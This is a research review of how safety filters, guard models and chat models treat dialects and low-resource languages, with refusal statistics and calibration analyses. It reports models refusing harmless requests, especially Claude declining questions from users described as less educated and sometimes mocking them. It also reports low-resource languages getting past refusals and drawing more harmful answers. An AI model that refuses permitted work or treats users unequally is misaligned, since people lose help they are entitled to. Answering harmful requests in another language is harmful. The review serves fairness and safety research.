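Comparing a text in standard English with the same text in dialect avoids the problem in the grammar comparison. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) did this in *Not Safe for All* for filters that screen requests to image generators. This is only a related case, because the filters judge whether a picture would be harmful, and a request for a violent picture isn't itself a threat or an insult.

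The study began with 4,616 prompts in standard English, 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful. GPT-5.4 translated each into AAE, Chicano English (a variety influenced by Spanish), Singlish, Indian English and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts. Kim and colleagues ran them through three text filters: NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial service. The table gives the false positive rate and then the miss rate, in percent.

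| Prompts | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 15.6 / 28.4 | 3.8 / 62.7 | 0.2 / 70.0 |
| AAE | 32.4 / 11.9 | 8.1 / 47.6 | 0.1 / 73.1 |
| Chicano English | 43.8 / 23.9 | 2.8 / 54.8 | 0.2 / 71.8 |
| Singlish | 21.3 / 25.9 | 8.6 / 58.1 | 0.3 / 71.5 |
| Indian English | 15.7 / 30.6 | 1.3 / 65.4 | 0.2 / 70.2 |
| Jamaican English | 8.0 / 26.8 | 6.5 / 58.3 | 0.2 / 74.6 |

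NSFW-T made more false positives and fewer misses on AAE prompts, as it would with a lower threshold. Its scores rose by about the same amount on harmless prompts (0.14) as on harmful ones (0.13). A request for a black and white photograph of an unmade bed scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in AAE. Kim and colleagues also say that LatentGuard "over-flags" harmful dialect prompts, although the filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts.

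OpenAI's service, by contrast, missed slightly more harmful prompts in dialect than in standard English. It missed 70 percent even in standard English, probably in part because the harmful set includes several hundred prompts about logos, cartoon characters and political figures, which a general moderation service may not be designed to block. It also missed more harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German (75.9 against 68.1 percent), and more in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic (74.8 against 72.3 percent).

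### The typo control

To test the effect of unfamiliarity, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard English prompts until a separate language model, CLIP, placed each altered prompt as far from the original as the dialect version was. If unfamiliarity alone explains the filters' errors, the typos should cause the same errors as the dialect. The table shows some of the changes, in percentage points.

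| Filter and error | Variety | Change with dialect | Change with matching typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, false positives | AAE | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| NSFW-T, false positives | Chicano English | +28.2 | -0.1 |
| LatentGuard, false positives | AAE | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| LatentGuard, false positives | Jamaican English | +2.7 | +5.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation API, misses | AAE | +3.1 | +1.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation API, misses | Jamaican English | +4.6 | +2.8 |

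Kim and colleagues conclude that filters penalize features of dialect and that general strangeness has a negligible effect. The NSFW-T results support this well, especially the false positives on Jamaican English. Those prompts were slightly further from standard English than the AAE prompts, yet NSFW-T flagged them only half as often as the standard versions. Distance from standard English can't explain that, but the filter's associations with particular words or spellings could.

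The conclusion is much weaker for the other two filters. Typos alone account for most of LatentGuard's extra false positives on AAE and more than half of the OpenAI service's extra misses on Jamaican English, so unfamiliarity looks like a substantial part of the problem for both filters.

Typos are also an imperfect stand-in for an unfamiliar dialect, because they destroy the words a filter relies on. One violent prompt scored 0.77 on NSFW-T as written, 0.84 in AAE, and only 0.13 with typos such as "grotgsque" and "flesy". A real dialect leaves most of those words readable, but its grammar could still cause errors that a test with typos would not reveal.

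Results for PromptGuard also point towards unfamiliarity. This safeguard adds a learned safety signal to each prompt before the picture is generated. It spoiled about 20 percent of harmless pictures for standard English prompts and between 40 and 50 percent for each of the five dialects, including Indian English, on which NSFW-T had performed almost exactly as it did on standard English. Since PromptGuard did badly on all five, it probably hasn't learned a separate bias against each one. The measure is coarse, though, because it counts any picture that drifts far enough from the request as spoiled, whatever the reason.

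### Retraining the filter

Kim and colleagues also trained new filters of the same type as NSFW-T on their own prompts. When the training data contained only standard English, the false positive rate on a dialect differed from the standard English rate by 11.5 percentage points on average, mostly because the filter over-flagged dialect. This seems to conflict with the typo control, because a filter that saw no dialect in training could not have learned from the labels to link dialect with harm.

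The filter's errors on dialect look more arbitrary, as might be expected on text it was never trained to handle, than inherited from DistilBERT, the language model it was built on. DistilBERT had already learned from a large body of general text and may have picked up an association between dialect and harm there. But a stable inherited association should show up more evenly across the ten training runs, which all started from DistilBERT, and the gap varied a lot between them (with a standard deviation of 7.4 points).

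The way the researchers wrote the prompts could also be responsible. They turned the harmless ones into dense lists of keywords and camera settings ("35mm lens", "8k"), while the harmful examples read more like sentences. A filter trained on these may have learned that lists are safe. Translating a list into dialect makes it more conversational, as when "dynamic jump trick" becomes "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and that could be enough to make it look harmful. The filter would then have learned to associate harm with a style of writing rather than with a dialect.

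Kim and colleagues varied the share of training prompts in dialect while keeping the total number of prompts fixed. A tiny share of dialect nearly removed the problem.

| Share of training data in standard English | Ordinary training | Balanced batches | Balanced batches plus extra weight on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.5 | Not possible | Not possible |
| 99.5% | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
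| 99.0% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| One sixth (equal shares) | 0.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

The figures are the average gap in false positive rates between a dialect and standard English, in percentage points. With balanced batches, the filter is trained on each combination of dialect and label equally often, even if the few dialect examples must be repeated. Almost all of the benefit at 99.5 percent came from this balancing, and also focusing on the worst-served group added almost nothing.

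One percent of the training data is only about 40 prompts. If 40 examples could fix a deployed classifier, retraining would be an easy alternative to sending dialect posts elsewhere, but there are good reasons to doubt the result carries over. In most settings, the retrained filters classified more than 99.9 percent of the test prompts correctly, so the task was far easier than judging real posts. The same model also translated the training and test prompts, in the same style.

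The success of retraining also doesn't settle which explanation is right, because correctly labeled dialect examples give a filter both more exposure to the dialect and evidence that it can be harmless. Zhou and colleagues' relabeling experiment is more useful here because it changed only the labels.

A model wrote all the dialect prompts, and no native speaker checked them. Kim and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate them back into standard English, and an automated judge found the same content in 98.5 percent of cases. This suggests that the meaning was preserved, but it is little evidence that anyone writes that way. The supposed AAE version of the skateboarding prompt, which added the word "sick", scored 0.92 on NSFW-T, against 0.05 for the original. Back-translation would turn "sick" into something like "impressive", so the check would find nothing wrong, even though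 the filter may have reacted to slang that the first model added.

### Reclaimed words

Some communities have reclaimed slurs used against them as ordinary or affectionate words. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of short test cases by Röttger and colleagues, includes harmless uses of such words. Sabadin and colleagues report that the four systems in the original test classified about 18 to 40 percent of these cases correctly, and the two commercial services did worst. The same systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly.

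The errors on single words look much more like learned links between those words and harm than like general confusion. A BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets got 17 of 19 harmless sentences with the "-a" spelling of the n-word right, while one trained on the Founta tweets got all 19 wrong, as did Perspective API. With "queer", the Founta model got 11 of 15 sentences right and the Davidson model got none. The two BERT models had the same design, so the difference must come mainly from the tweets and labels they were trained on. There are too few sentences per word for the exact percentages to mean much, but a classifier that was merely uncertain would be unlikely to produce such all-or-nothing results.

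These results are dated, and newer systems do better on some tests. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two current guard models, on pairs of similar-looking harmful and harmless texts in eleven languages. The evidence is indirect because the study compares languages, not dialects of English. The more capable systems were better at telling the texts apart in nine of the languages, but performed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker.

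A model that sees only the message can't reliably classify some texts, even with more data or better labels. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult to a 13-year-old and harmless from an older brother planning a surprise present. A reclaimed slur can likewise be an insult from one person and a greeting from another. The model would be right to be unsure in such cases, and a reviewer would need to see the conversation to do any better.

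### Idioms

Both explanations can apply to the same idiom. In "die die must try", the word "die" is familiar to a classifier, often from threats, but the phrase as a whole may be new to it. If the classifier can't use the meaning of the phrase, the familiar word determines the score. The unfamiliar phrase then produces a confident error, because the classifier still has evidence from the word but lacks the relevant evidence from the phrase. None of the experiments above measured errors on local idioms like this one, so how often they occur is unknown.

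Harris and colleagues give one example of violent figurative language, a tweet about two professional wrestlers: "Why don't kane beat the hell out of cm punk he need it". One of their classifiers labeled it offensive and the other hate speech. When the researchers changed "hell" to "h***", both classifiers labeled it normal, although the tweet still called for a beating. The labels had depended on a mild swear word rather than the violence. A classifier like that would wrongly flag a wrestling fan and could miss a politely worded threat, and it could make either mistake with high confidence.

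## Do chat models refuse dialect speakers more often or less often?

Researchers have found that some chat models refuse more often when a user writes in an unfamiliar variety, some refuse less often, and several refuse at nearly the same rate. The results differ partly because the experiments did. Some used requests written in dialect, others only described the user, and some counted a request for clarification as a refusal.

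A low refusal rate is also good only if the requests are harmless. Refusing a harmless request is the chat model's equivalent of a false positive, while answering a harmful one is equivalent to a miss.

### Stating an identity and writing in dialect

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested whether chat models treat users who state who they are differently from users who only write in a dialect. They took 2,219 unfinished sentences from a dataset built on Wikipedia, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". They asked two small open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, to respond to each in one sentence. The topics (gender, race, religion and politics) are sensitive, but the task is harmless.

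Both models received every unfinished sentence six times, each time with a different instruction. Three instructions were in standard English and stated an identity, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", with "White" or "Singaporean" replacing "Black" in the other two. The remaining three stated no identity. One was in AAE ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), one in Singlish ("Eh, I need help with this leh") and one in plain standard English.

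Qwen never refused, so the refusal results are for Gemma alone. Haq and Saldías detected refusals with a list of phrases. Two reviewers checked 504 replies and found that the list had missed two or three refusals and had not wrongly flagged any replies. The table covers the 2,201 unfinished sentences in the refusal analysis.

| Instruction | Refusals | Refusal rate | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
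| Standard English, states "Black" | 637 | 28.9% | 630 | 7 |
| Standard English, states "White" | 455 | 20.7% | 440 | 15 |
| Standard English, states "Singaporean" | 414 | 18.8% | 408 | 6 |
| AAE, no profile | 119 | 5.4% | 116 | 3 |
| Standard English, no profile | 100 | 4.5% | 95 | 5 |
| Singlish, no profile | 18 | 0.8% | 16 | 2 |

Haq and Saldías estimate that stating "Black" instead of "White" raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points, after adjusting for how often each unfinished sentence drew refusals. The two instructions differ by one word, so the increase is good evidence that Gemma reacted to the stated identity. Haq and Saldías also point out that many chatbots store facts about their users. A user who once mentioned being Black could get more refusals in later conversations without knowing why.

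The paper's other main conclusion is that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", getting around the model's safety training and reducing refusals to almost nothing. For AAE, the paper's own counts contradict this. The AAE instruction drew 119 refusals and the plain standard English one drew 100. Both drew far fewer than the instructions with a stated identity, so refusals fell because the identity was left out.

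Haq and Saldías report that switching to dialect cuts the odds of a refusal by more than 98 percent, but that figure applies to the White user, whose "dialect" they coded as the plain standard English instruction. It therefore compares standard English without a profile to standard English with one, and involves no AAE or Singlish. Among instructions without a profile, they estimate that the refusal rate is 0.6 points higher for AAE than for standard English and 3.5 points lower for Singlish. The claim that dialect switches off Gemma's caution about politics and religion has the same weakness, since a third of the "dialect" replies it rests on were responses to standard English.

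The drop in refusals for Singlish, from 100 to 18, is too large to put down to chance. But 79 of the 82 fewer refusals were soft. A typical soft refusal was a request to finish the sentence or provide the full prompt, which is a fairly sensible reply to half a sentence. Haq and Saldías count such replies as refusals because users don't get what they asked for and have to do extra work. This is a reasonable measure of the burden on users, but it provides little evidence about safety training.

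They argue that genuine confusion would have affected all six instructions equally, because the unfinished sentences were the same. But the instructions differed in more than dialect. The Singlish one asks for an "answer" where the plain one asks for a "response", and it adds "I need help with this". Small differences like these could change how often Gemma treats part of the request as missing. The experiment used one fixed sentence for each dialect, so it can't separate the effect of Singlish from the effect of that sentence. Repeating the sentence 2,201 times gives a precise result for it, but doesn't show whether other Singlish sentences would have the same effect.

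Refusal rates can depend heavily on how a prompt is worded. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 15 stated identities and nine paraphrases of the prompts. When asked to judge whether a text was offensive, models tended to refuse more often if the prompt did not insist on an answer. With such prompts, refusal rates were 74.3 percent for Llama2-13B and 39.7 percent for Gemma2-9B. The stated identities mattered less in more capable models, so the penalty that Haq and Saldías found for stating "Black" may be smaller in today's leading systems.

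Hard refusals would be better evidence about safety training, but only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were hard. There were three with the AAE instruction, five with plain standard English and two with Singlish, which is far too few to compare. The unfinished sentences were all in standard English. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model and checked them against linguistic descriptions, without involving native speakers.

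The experiment leaves little support for the claim that dialect lowers refusals. The AAE instruction made little or no difference, and one Singlish sentence made one small model less likely to ask for clarification. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the whole request is in dialect, or when the request is harmful.

Haq and Saldías also warn that dialect speakers get harsher answers. They used a classifier to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reply portrays its subject negatively, then subtracted the estimate for the original Wikipedia text. The result was 0.006 higher for AAE and 0.016 higher for Singlish than for the plain instruction. Differences this small would be hard for a reader to notice.

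### Users described as less educated

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) studied the effects of users' stated education and English proficiency, and found a large rise in refusals in only one of three models. Each model received 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, either with no bio or after a short bio of an invented user. Any reply that didn't choose an answer counted as a refusal. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

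| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bio | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| US, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| US, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude refused foreign users with less education three times as often as users with no bio. No other combination of model and user showed a clear rise in refusals.

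Some of the bios are in non-standard English. A Texan with little schooling writes that "my talkin' ain't always proper", and a Russian villager writes "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" If non-standard grammar alone caused refusals, the rate should also have risen for the less educated Americans, but it fell slightly. Each group combines several bios, though, so the table can't isolate the effect of grammar.

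In a smaller experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote pairs of user bios that differed in education but used very similar language. Claude answered 94.8 percent of the science questions correctly for a more educated Iranian user and 69.3 percent for a less educated one. For American users, the figures were 94.1 and 91.7 percent. A refused question can't count as correct, so refusals probably explain part of the drop. Because the language hardly changed within each pair, Claude must have reacted mainly to the stated education, and much more strongly when the user was Iranian.

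Many of these refusals had little to do with danger. Claude declined to tell a villager who liked fishing and old cars on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question didn't fit those interests. In other replies, it said the terminology seemed too technical for the user's life experience. It did cite safety when it refused to tell a less educated Russian user which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, but it answered the same question ("nuclear") when the prompt included no user bio. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 percent of the Claude refusals to less educated users that they read.

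These models date from 2023 and 2024, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated bios are caricatures. The result could still matter for dialect speakers if a model infers low education from the way someone writes. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found that three chat models made similar inferences, rating AAE tweets as less intelligent and less articulate than standard English versions with the same meaning. But no experiment described here shows a model refusing a request because of such an inference.

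### Refusing to rate a tweet

Kondapally and colleagues took 2,019 AAE tweets that crowd workers had rewritten in standard English and asked models to score both versions of each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including rudeness, laziness and stupidity. Llama-3.1-8B declined to score 42 percent of the AAE tweets and 39 percent of the standard English ones. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 almost never refused.

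When Llama refused, it usually said that the task would mean profiling or judging a person. That is a fair objection to being asked how stupid someone's tweet is. It applies equally to both versions of the tweet, which is consistent with the small gap in refusal rates. When both versions appeared in the same prompt, the refusal rate was 11 percent for each, but the rates had to match because refusing to compare the two tweets counts as refusing both.

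Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama to give both versions the same scores. Refusals fell to 5.46 percent for AAE and 2.85 percent for standard English. The AAE rate was now almost twice the standard English rate, although the gap was still only about three points. If these rates refer to the 173 test tweets listed for the retrained model, they amount to about nine refusals for AAE and five for standard English.

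In this experiment, the text that the model judges is in dialect, but the instructions are in standard English. The results are therefore more relevant to a platform that uses a chat model as a moderator than to a dialect speaker who asks a chatbot for help. A small test of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was closer to an ordinary conversation. The model received the same requests in standard English and in AAE, including one about how to make money quickly, and answered each version ten times. GPT-4o scored how well the replies fitted human values, and the scores were nearly identical for the two versions. This test didn't count refusals, and it used a limited set of requests, with AAE versions written by another model, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

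### Harmless requests in other languages and scripts

Evidence from outside English is indirect, but it includes much larger changes in refusal rates, in both directions. In Hassan and Hossain's Bangla experiment, one chat model, the Bangla model TigerLLM-9B, refused nine of 15 harmless dialect prompts (60 percent) even without the added guard, compared with two of 15 harmless standard Bangla prompts (13.3 percent).

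The dialect prompts came from a collection built for detecting hate speech, so even the harmless ones may have touched on more sensitive subjects. Changes of script allow a cleaner comparison, because Hassan and Hossain produced those versions by rule from standard Bangla prompts, leaving the subjects unchanged. TigerLLM-9B refused nine of 15 harmless prompts written in Latin letters, and ten of 15 when some of the nouns were also in English. The unfamiliar form is the most likely cause. Deliberate misspellings in Bangla script had no such effect, with two refusals out of 15.

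Two other models in the experiment, BanglaLLama and TituLLM, refused none of the dialect prompts, harmless or harmful, when run without the guard, so we can't tell from their results whether dialect makes refusals more or less likely.

*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, also found many refusals of harmless prompts. A Mistral model refused 61.6 percent of them in Punjabi, but this was an extreme case. The overall refusal rate for harmless prompts was between 4 and 9 percent.

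In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral sentence-completion prompts in English and none in Swahili, although the prompts used the same templates and described the same groups of people. A Gemini model refused none in either language. The paper suggests that particular English words triggered GPT-5.2's refusals and that the Swahili versions lacked those triggers.

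The two explanations for classifier errors could also account for these opposite results. A model that treats unfamiliar writing as risky will refuse more requests in an unfamiliar language or script, while one that has learned to refuse at certain English words will refuse less often when those words are missing. AAE shares most of its vocabulary with standard English, so the trigger words would usually remain and the refusal rate might hardly change. This would fit the small differences for AAE in Gemma and Llama, but none of the experiments tested it directly.

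### Refusing and failing to understand

Tests with harmful requests have mostly found fewer refusals outside English. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in four West African languages, which are not dialects of English. The model refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala.

Each language had only 14 requests, so a single reply changes a rate by about seven percentage points. The West African requests also differed from the English ones in more than language, because they were not translations. Faruna detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases, so a refusal written in Yoruba could have counted as an answer, and the true fall in refusals may be smaller than the measured one.

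A model that misunderstands a harmful request may neither refuse it nor give a harmful answer. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts replies to harmful requests into refusals, harmful answers and "deflections", which are neither and usually miss the point. The table compares the percentages for English and seven African languages.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Harmful answer, English | Harmful answer, African languages | Deflected, English | Deflected, African languages |
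|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3 | 17.8 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Grok-4 | 72.1 | 78.7 | 23.1 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 76.0 | 53.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 5.0 | 24 |

GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both refused about 38 percentage points less often in the African languages than in English. GPT-3.5 gave no more harmful answers than it did in English, because deflections replaced the refusals, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more than twice as many. An operator who tracked only refusals would see the same change in both models and miss that only Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dangerous in those languages. Grok-4 refused slightly more often outside English.

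Models probably deflect some requests that they understand, which Haq and Saldías would call soft refusal. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9 percent of the requests in English, a language it understands well. The labels are less reliable outside English. GPT-4.1 assigned them, and Akinode and colleagues found that it agreed less with native speakers in languages with less training data.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language judged whether each reply was harmful, whether it was helpful, and whether the model had understood the request.

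Refusal rates reached 69 percent in English and fell as low as zero in Yoruba. Anyanwu and colleagues attribute the difference to models failing to understand the requests. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, showed understanding of only 28 percent of the Yoruba requests. But GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful compliance was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. It must have understood many of the requests it failed to refuse, so misunderstanding doesn't explain everything.

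The rate of harmful replies reached as high as 50 percent in Pidgin and 63 percent in English. At least one model therefore understood Pidgin well enough to give harmful answers often, so an operator can't assume that a chatbot which rarely refuses in Pidgin is confused. All 400 requests were harmful, so the experiment doesn't show whether chatbots refuse innocent questions more often in Pidgin than in English.

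## Can a classifier tell that it does not understand a dialect?

Abstaining, escalating and asking the user all depend on a signal that identifies doubtful texts. The easiest signal to obtain is the classifier's own confidence, which comes with every verdict. A harm score of 0.95 means 95 percent confidence that a post is harmful, and a score of 0.02 means 98 percent confidence that it is harmless. This signal helps dialect speakers only if confidence is lower on the posts that the classifier gets wrong.

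### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 of every 100 verdicts with 80 percent confidence are right. Researchers usually measure departures from this with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

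$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here N is the number of verdicts, M is the number of bins, and bin m holds n_m verdicts with accuracy acc_m and average confidence conf_m. Suppose a classifier gives 60 verdicts with 95 percent confidence and gets 48 (80 percent) of them right, and gives 40 verdicts with 65 percent confidence and gets 26 (65 percent) of them right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.15 in the first bin and equals it in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

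A reviewer benefits more from good ranking, meaning that wrong verdicts have lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 100 verdicts above have an AUROC of only about 0.59, because 12 of the 26 wrong ones are in the high-confidence bin.

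A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gives the example of a model that reports 30 percent confidence in every answer and gets 30 percent of them right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is close to zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A badly calibrated classifier can still separate them perfectly. If it is often wrong but reports 99 percent confidence in its right verdicts and 97 percent in its wrong ones, a threshold of 98 percent would send a reviewer all of its errors and none of its right verdicts.

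### The confidence of guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks and found that they were poorly calibrated and tended to be overconfident. For judging users' requests, average expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) ranged from 0.144 for WildGuard to 0.285 for the original Llama Guard. WildGuard's ECE varied from 0.044 on one benchmark to 0.338 on another, so good calibration on an operator's usual test set would be weak evidence of good calibration on an unfamiliar dialect.

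Newer results are mixed. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared four guard models with six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 English texts from seven benchmarks. The guards had an average expected calibration error of 0.13, against 0.205 for the general-purpose models, which were all overconfident. Hu also calculated how much a reviewer would help by taking over the half of the texts on which a model was least confident.

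| Model | ECE | Error rate on all texts | Error rate on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |

Qwen and OLMo have almost the same expected calibration error, but review cuts Qwen's error rate by about two thirds and OLMo's by less than a quarter. An operator who chose a model by its calibration would miss this difference.

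An overall ECE can also hide a group of texts on which confidence is badly wrong. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85 percent of the harmless texts. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on harmless ones. An overall ECE could hide the same problem on harmless posts in a dialect, but Hu's results are not broken down by dialect.

Some guards produce almost no scores that fall within a review band. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which examines guards that judge images as well as text, reports that 99.8 percent of the scores from a guard that reasons before its verdict were zero or one. A band between 0.5 and 0.9 would therefore receive at most two texts in a thousand. A guard that gave only a label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.043 and a much smoother spread of scores.

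More accurate classifiers don't necessarily have more reliable confidence either. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures how often a guard is wrong with more than 90 percent confidence. Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate guards compared, but had a high rate of these errors.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on hate speech. It tested four language models on HateCheck cases, which vary the group that a sentence mentions, so it is related to the dialect question but does not test dialect. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. The AUROC of their stated confidence was 0.925 for GLM and 0.904 for DeepSeek, but 0.778 for MiniMax. MiniMax made 84 percent of its errors with at least 90 percent confidence, so sending only its verdicts below that level to a reviewer would miss most of its errors.

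The model Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, but the models' average confidence in their errors did not differ systematically by group. If the same is true of errors on dialect, a review band will catch them no more readily than other errors.

### One threshold for many languages

Tests in other languages show how a model's confidence can change when text is less familiar. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models, language models that return a probability for each option of a fixed question, on matching items in English and 13 other languages. The tasks included exam questions and toxicity detection. For each model, they found the confidence threshold at which 95 percent of the accepted English answers were correct, then applied it to the other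 languages.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | -7.8 points | -5.0 points | 90.0% |
| Swahili | -7.3 points | -3.9 points | 90.6% |
| Hindi | -4.8 points | -2.9 points | 91.3% |
| Malay | -1.6 points | -1.3 points | 93.8% |

Confidence fell, but usually by less than accuracy did. The gap was largest on Swahili safety tasks, where accuracy dropped by 15 points and confidence by only 3 or 4. In Tamil, accepted answers were wrong twice as often as in English. Raising the confidence threshold there until accepted answers were again 95 percent correct would have cut coverage to 60 percent, compared with 85 percent in English.

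Confidence fell about two points less than accuracy on items translated by people, but this mismatch disappeared on items translated by a language model, probably because those translations stayed close to the English. Researchers who use a model to write dialect test prompts, as Kim and colleagues did for image filters, could therefore underestimate how overconfident a classifier is on text that people write.

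A classifier can also have low confidence when its answer is right. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether three commercial decision models could identify what a user wanted from 1,000 voice assistant requests, each in 51 languages. OpenAI's model correctly identified the request "Hey siri what's the time" in both English and Swahili, but with 98 percent confidence in English and 52 percent in Swahili. A system with a 90 percent confidence threshold would handle the English request itself and pass the Swahili one to a person.

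Models often gave the right answer with too little confidence to clear the threshold. OpenAI's model did so on 32 percent of all Swahili requests, against 22 percent in English. Among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often, averaged over the other languages. In every language, at most 8.2 percent of the answers that cleared the threshold were wrong.

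On a second task, judging how one sentence relates to another, the error rate above the threshold reached 29 percent in Urdu. Judging harm is probably closer to this task than to recognizing a request for the time. Du and colleagues also found that models stayed accurate across languages when identifying a text's topic, but became much less accurate when judging what a text implied or whether it was toxic. Dialect speakers could therefore face both problems, with needless reviews of posts the classifier got right and no review of some posts it got wrong.

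### Grimbly's test in 16 African languages

Grimbly tested how well a model's confidence ranks its answers in 16 African languages, none of which is a dialect of English. The main experiment used AfriMMLU, a set of 500 four-option exam questions that professionals translated from English. Seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered the questions, and Grimbly used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence.

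The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where the models also got only about half as many questions right. Grimbly then calculated the system's coverage for an operator who wants the same error rate in every language. Coverage here is the largest share of questions the system can answer without exceeding its English error rate, if it answers those on which its confidence is highest and abstains on the rest.

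Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered 69 percent of the English questions correctly, an error rate of 31 percent. In the African languages, it got 34 of every 100 questions right. With perfect ranking, it could have answered 49 of them at the same error rate, 34 rightly and 15 wrongly. With its actual ranking, it could have answered only about 5. Across all seven models, coverage was 7.6 percent, compared with 50.8 percent for perfect ranking. Low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the shortfall from full coverage.

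Recalibration didn't increase coverage. Grimbly used Platt scaling, which converts each confidence value into a new one along a rising curve fitted to separate questions. The ECE in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but coverage stayed at 7.5 percent on the questions used for this test, because a rising curve can't change how the answers rank by confidence. If a wrong answer had 95 percent confidence and a right one had 85 percent, recalibration might lower them to 45 and 38 percent, but the wrong answer would still rank higher.

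Recalibration can still help when the confidence threshold is fixed. At a threshold of 90 percent, an overconfident model accepts many wrong answers. After recalibration it would accept far fewer, but it would also send most of the right answers to a reviewer.

Larger models did not close the gap between English and the African languages in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, this separation became much better in English but improved less in the African languages. Accuracy rose from 55 to 82 percent in English but only from 30 to 39 percent in the African languages.

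The cause of the gap is unclear. The models' confidence may be a worse guide to correctness in African languages, or the questions may be harder for the models in those languages. Confidence also ranks answers poorly on hard English questions. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy matched African-language accuracy, the gap in AUROC almost vanished. On the hardest tenth of English questions, the AUROC was 0.54, below the African-language average.

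That comparison could hide a weakness, because it sets ordinary African-language questions against the English questions on which confidence works worst. Grimbly also compared questions that were equally difficult in English, and 54 to 91 percent of the gap remained, depending on the method. But the models still got fewer of these questions right in the African languages, so this comparison doesn't isolate confidence either. An operator faces the same low coverage whichever explanation is right, but the remedy differs, since a better measure of confidence would do little if the model cannot understand the questions.

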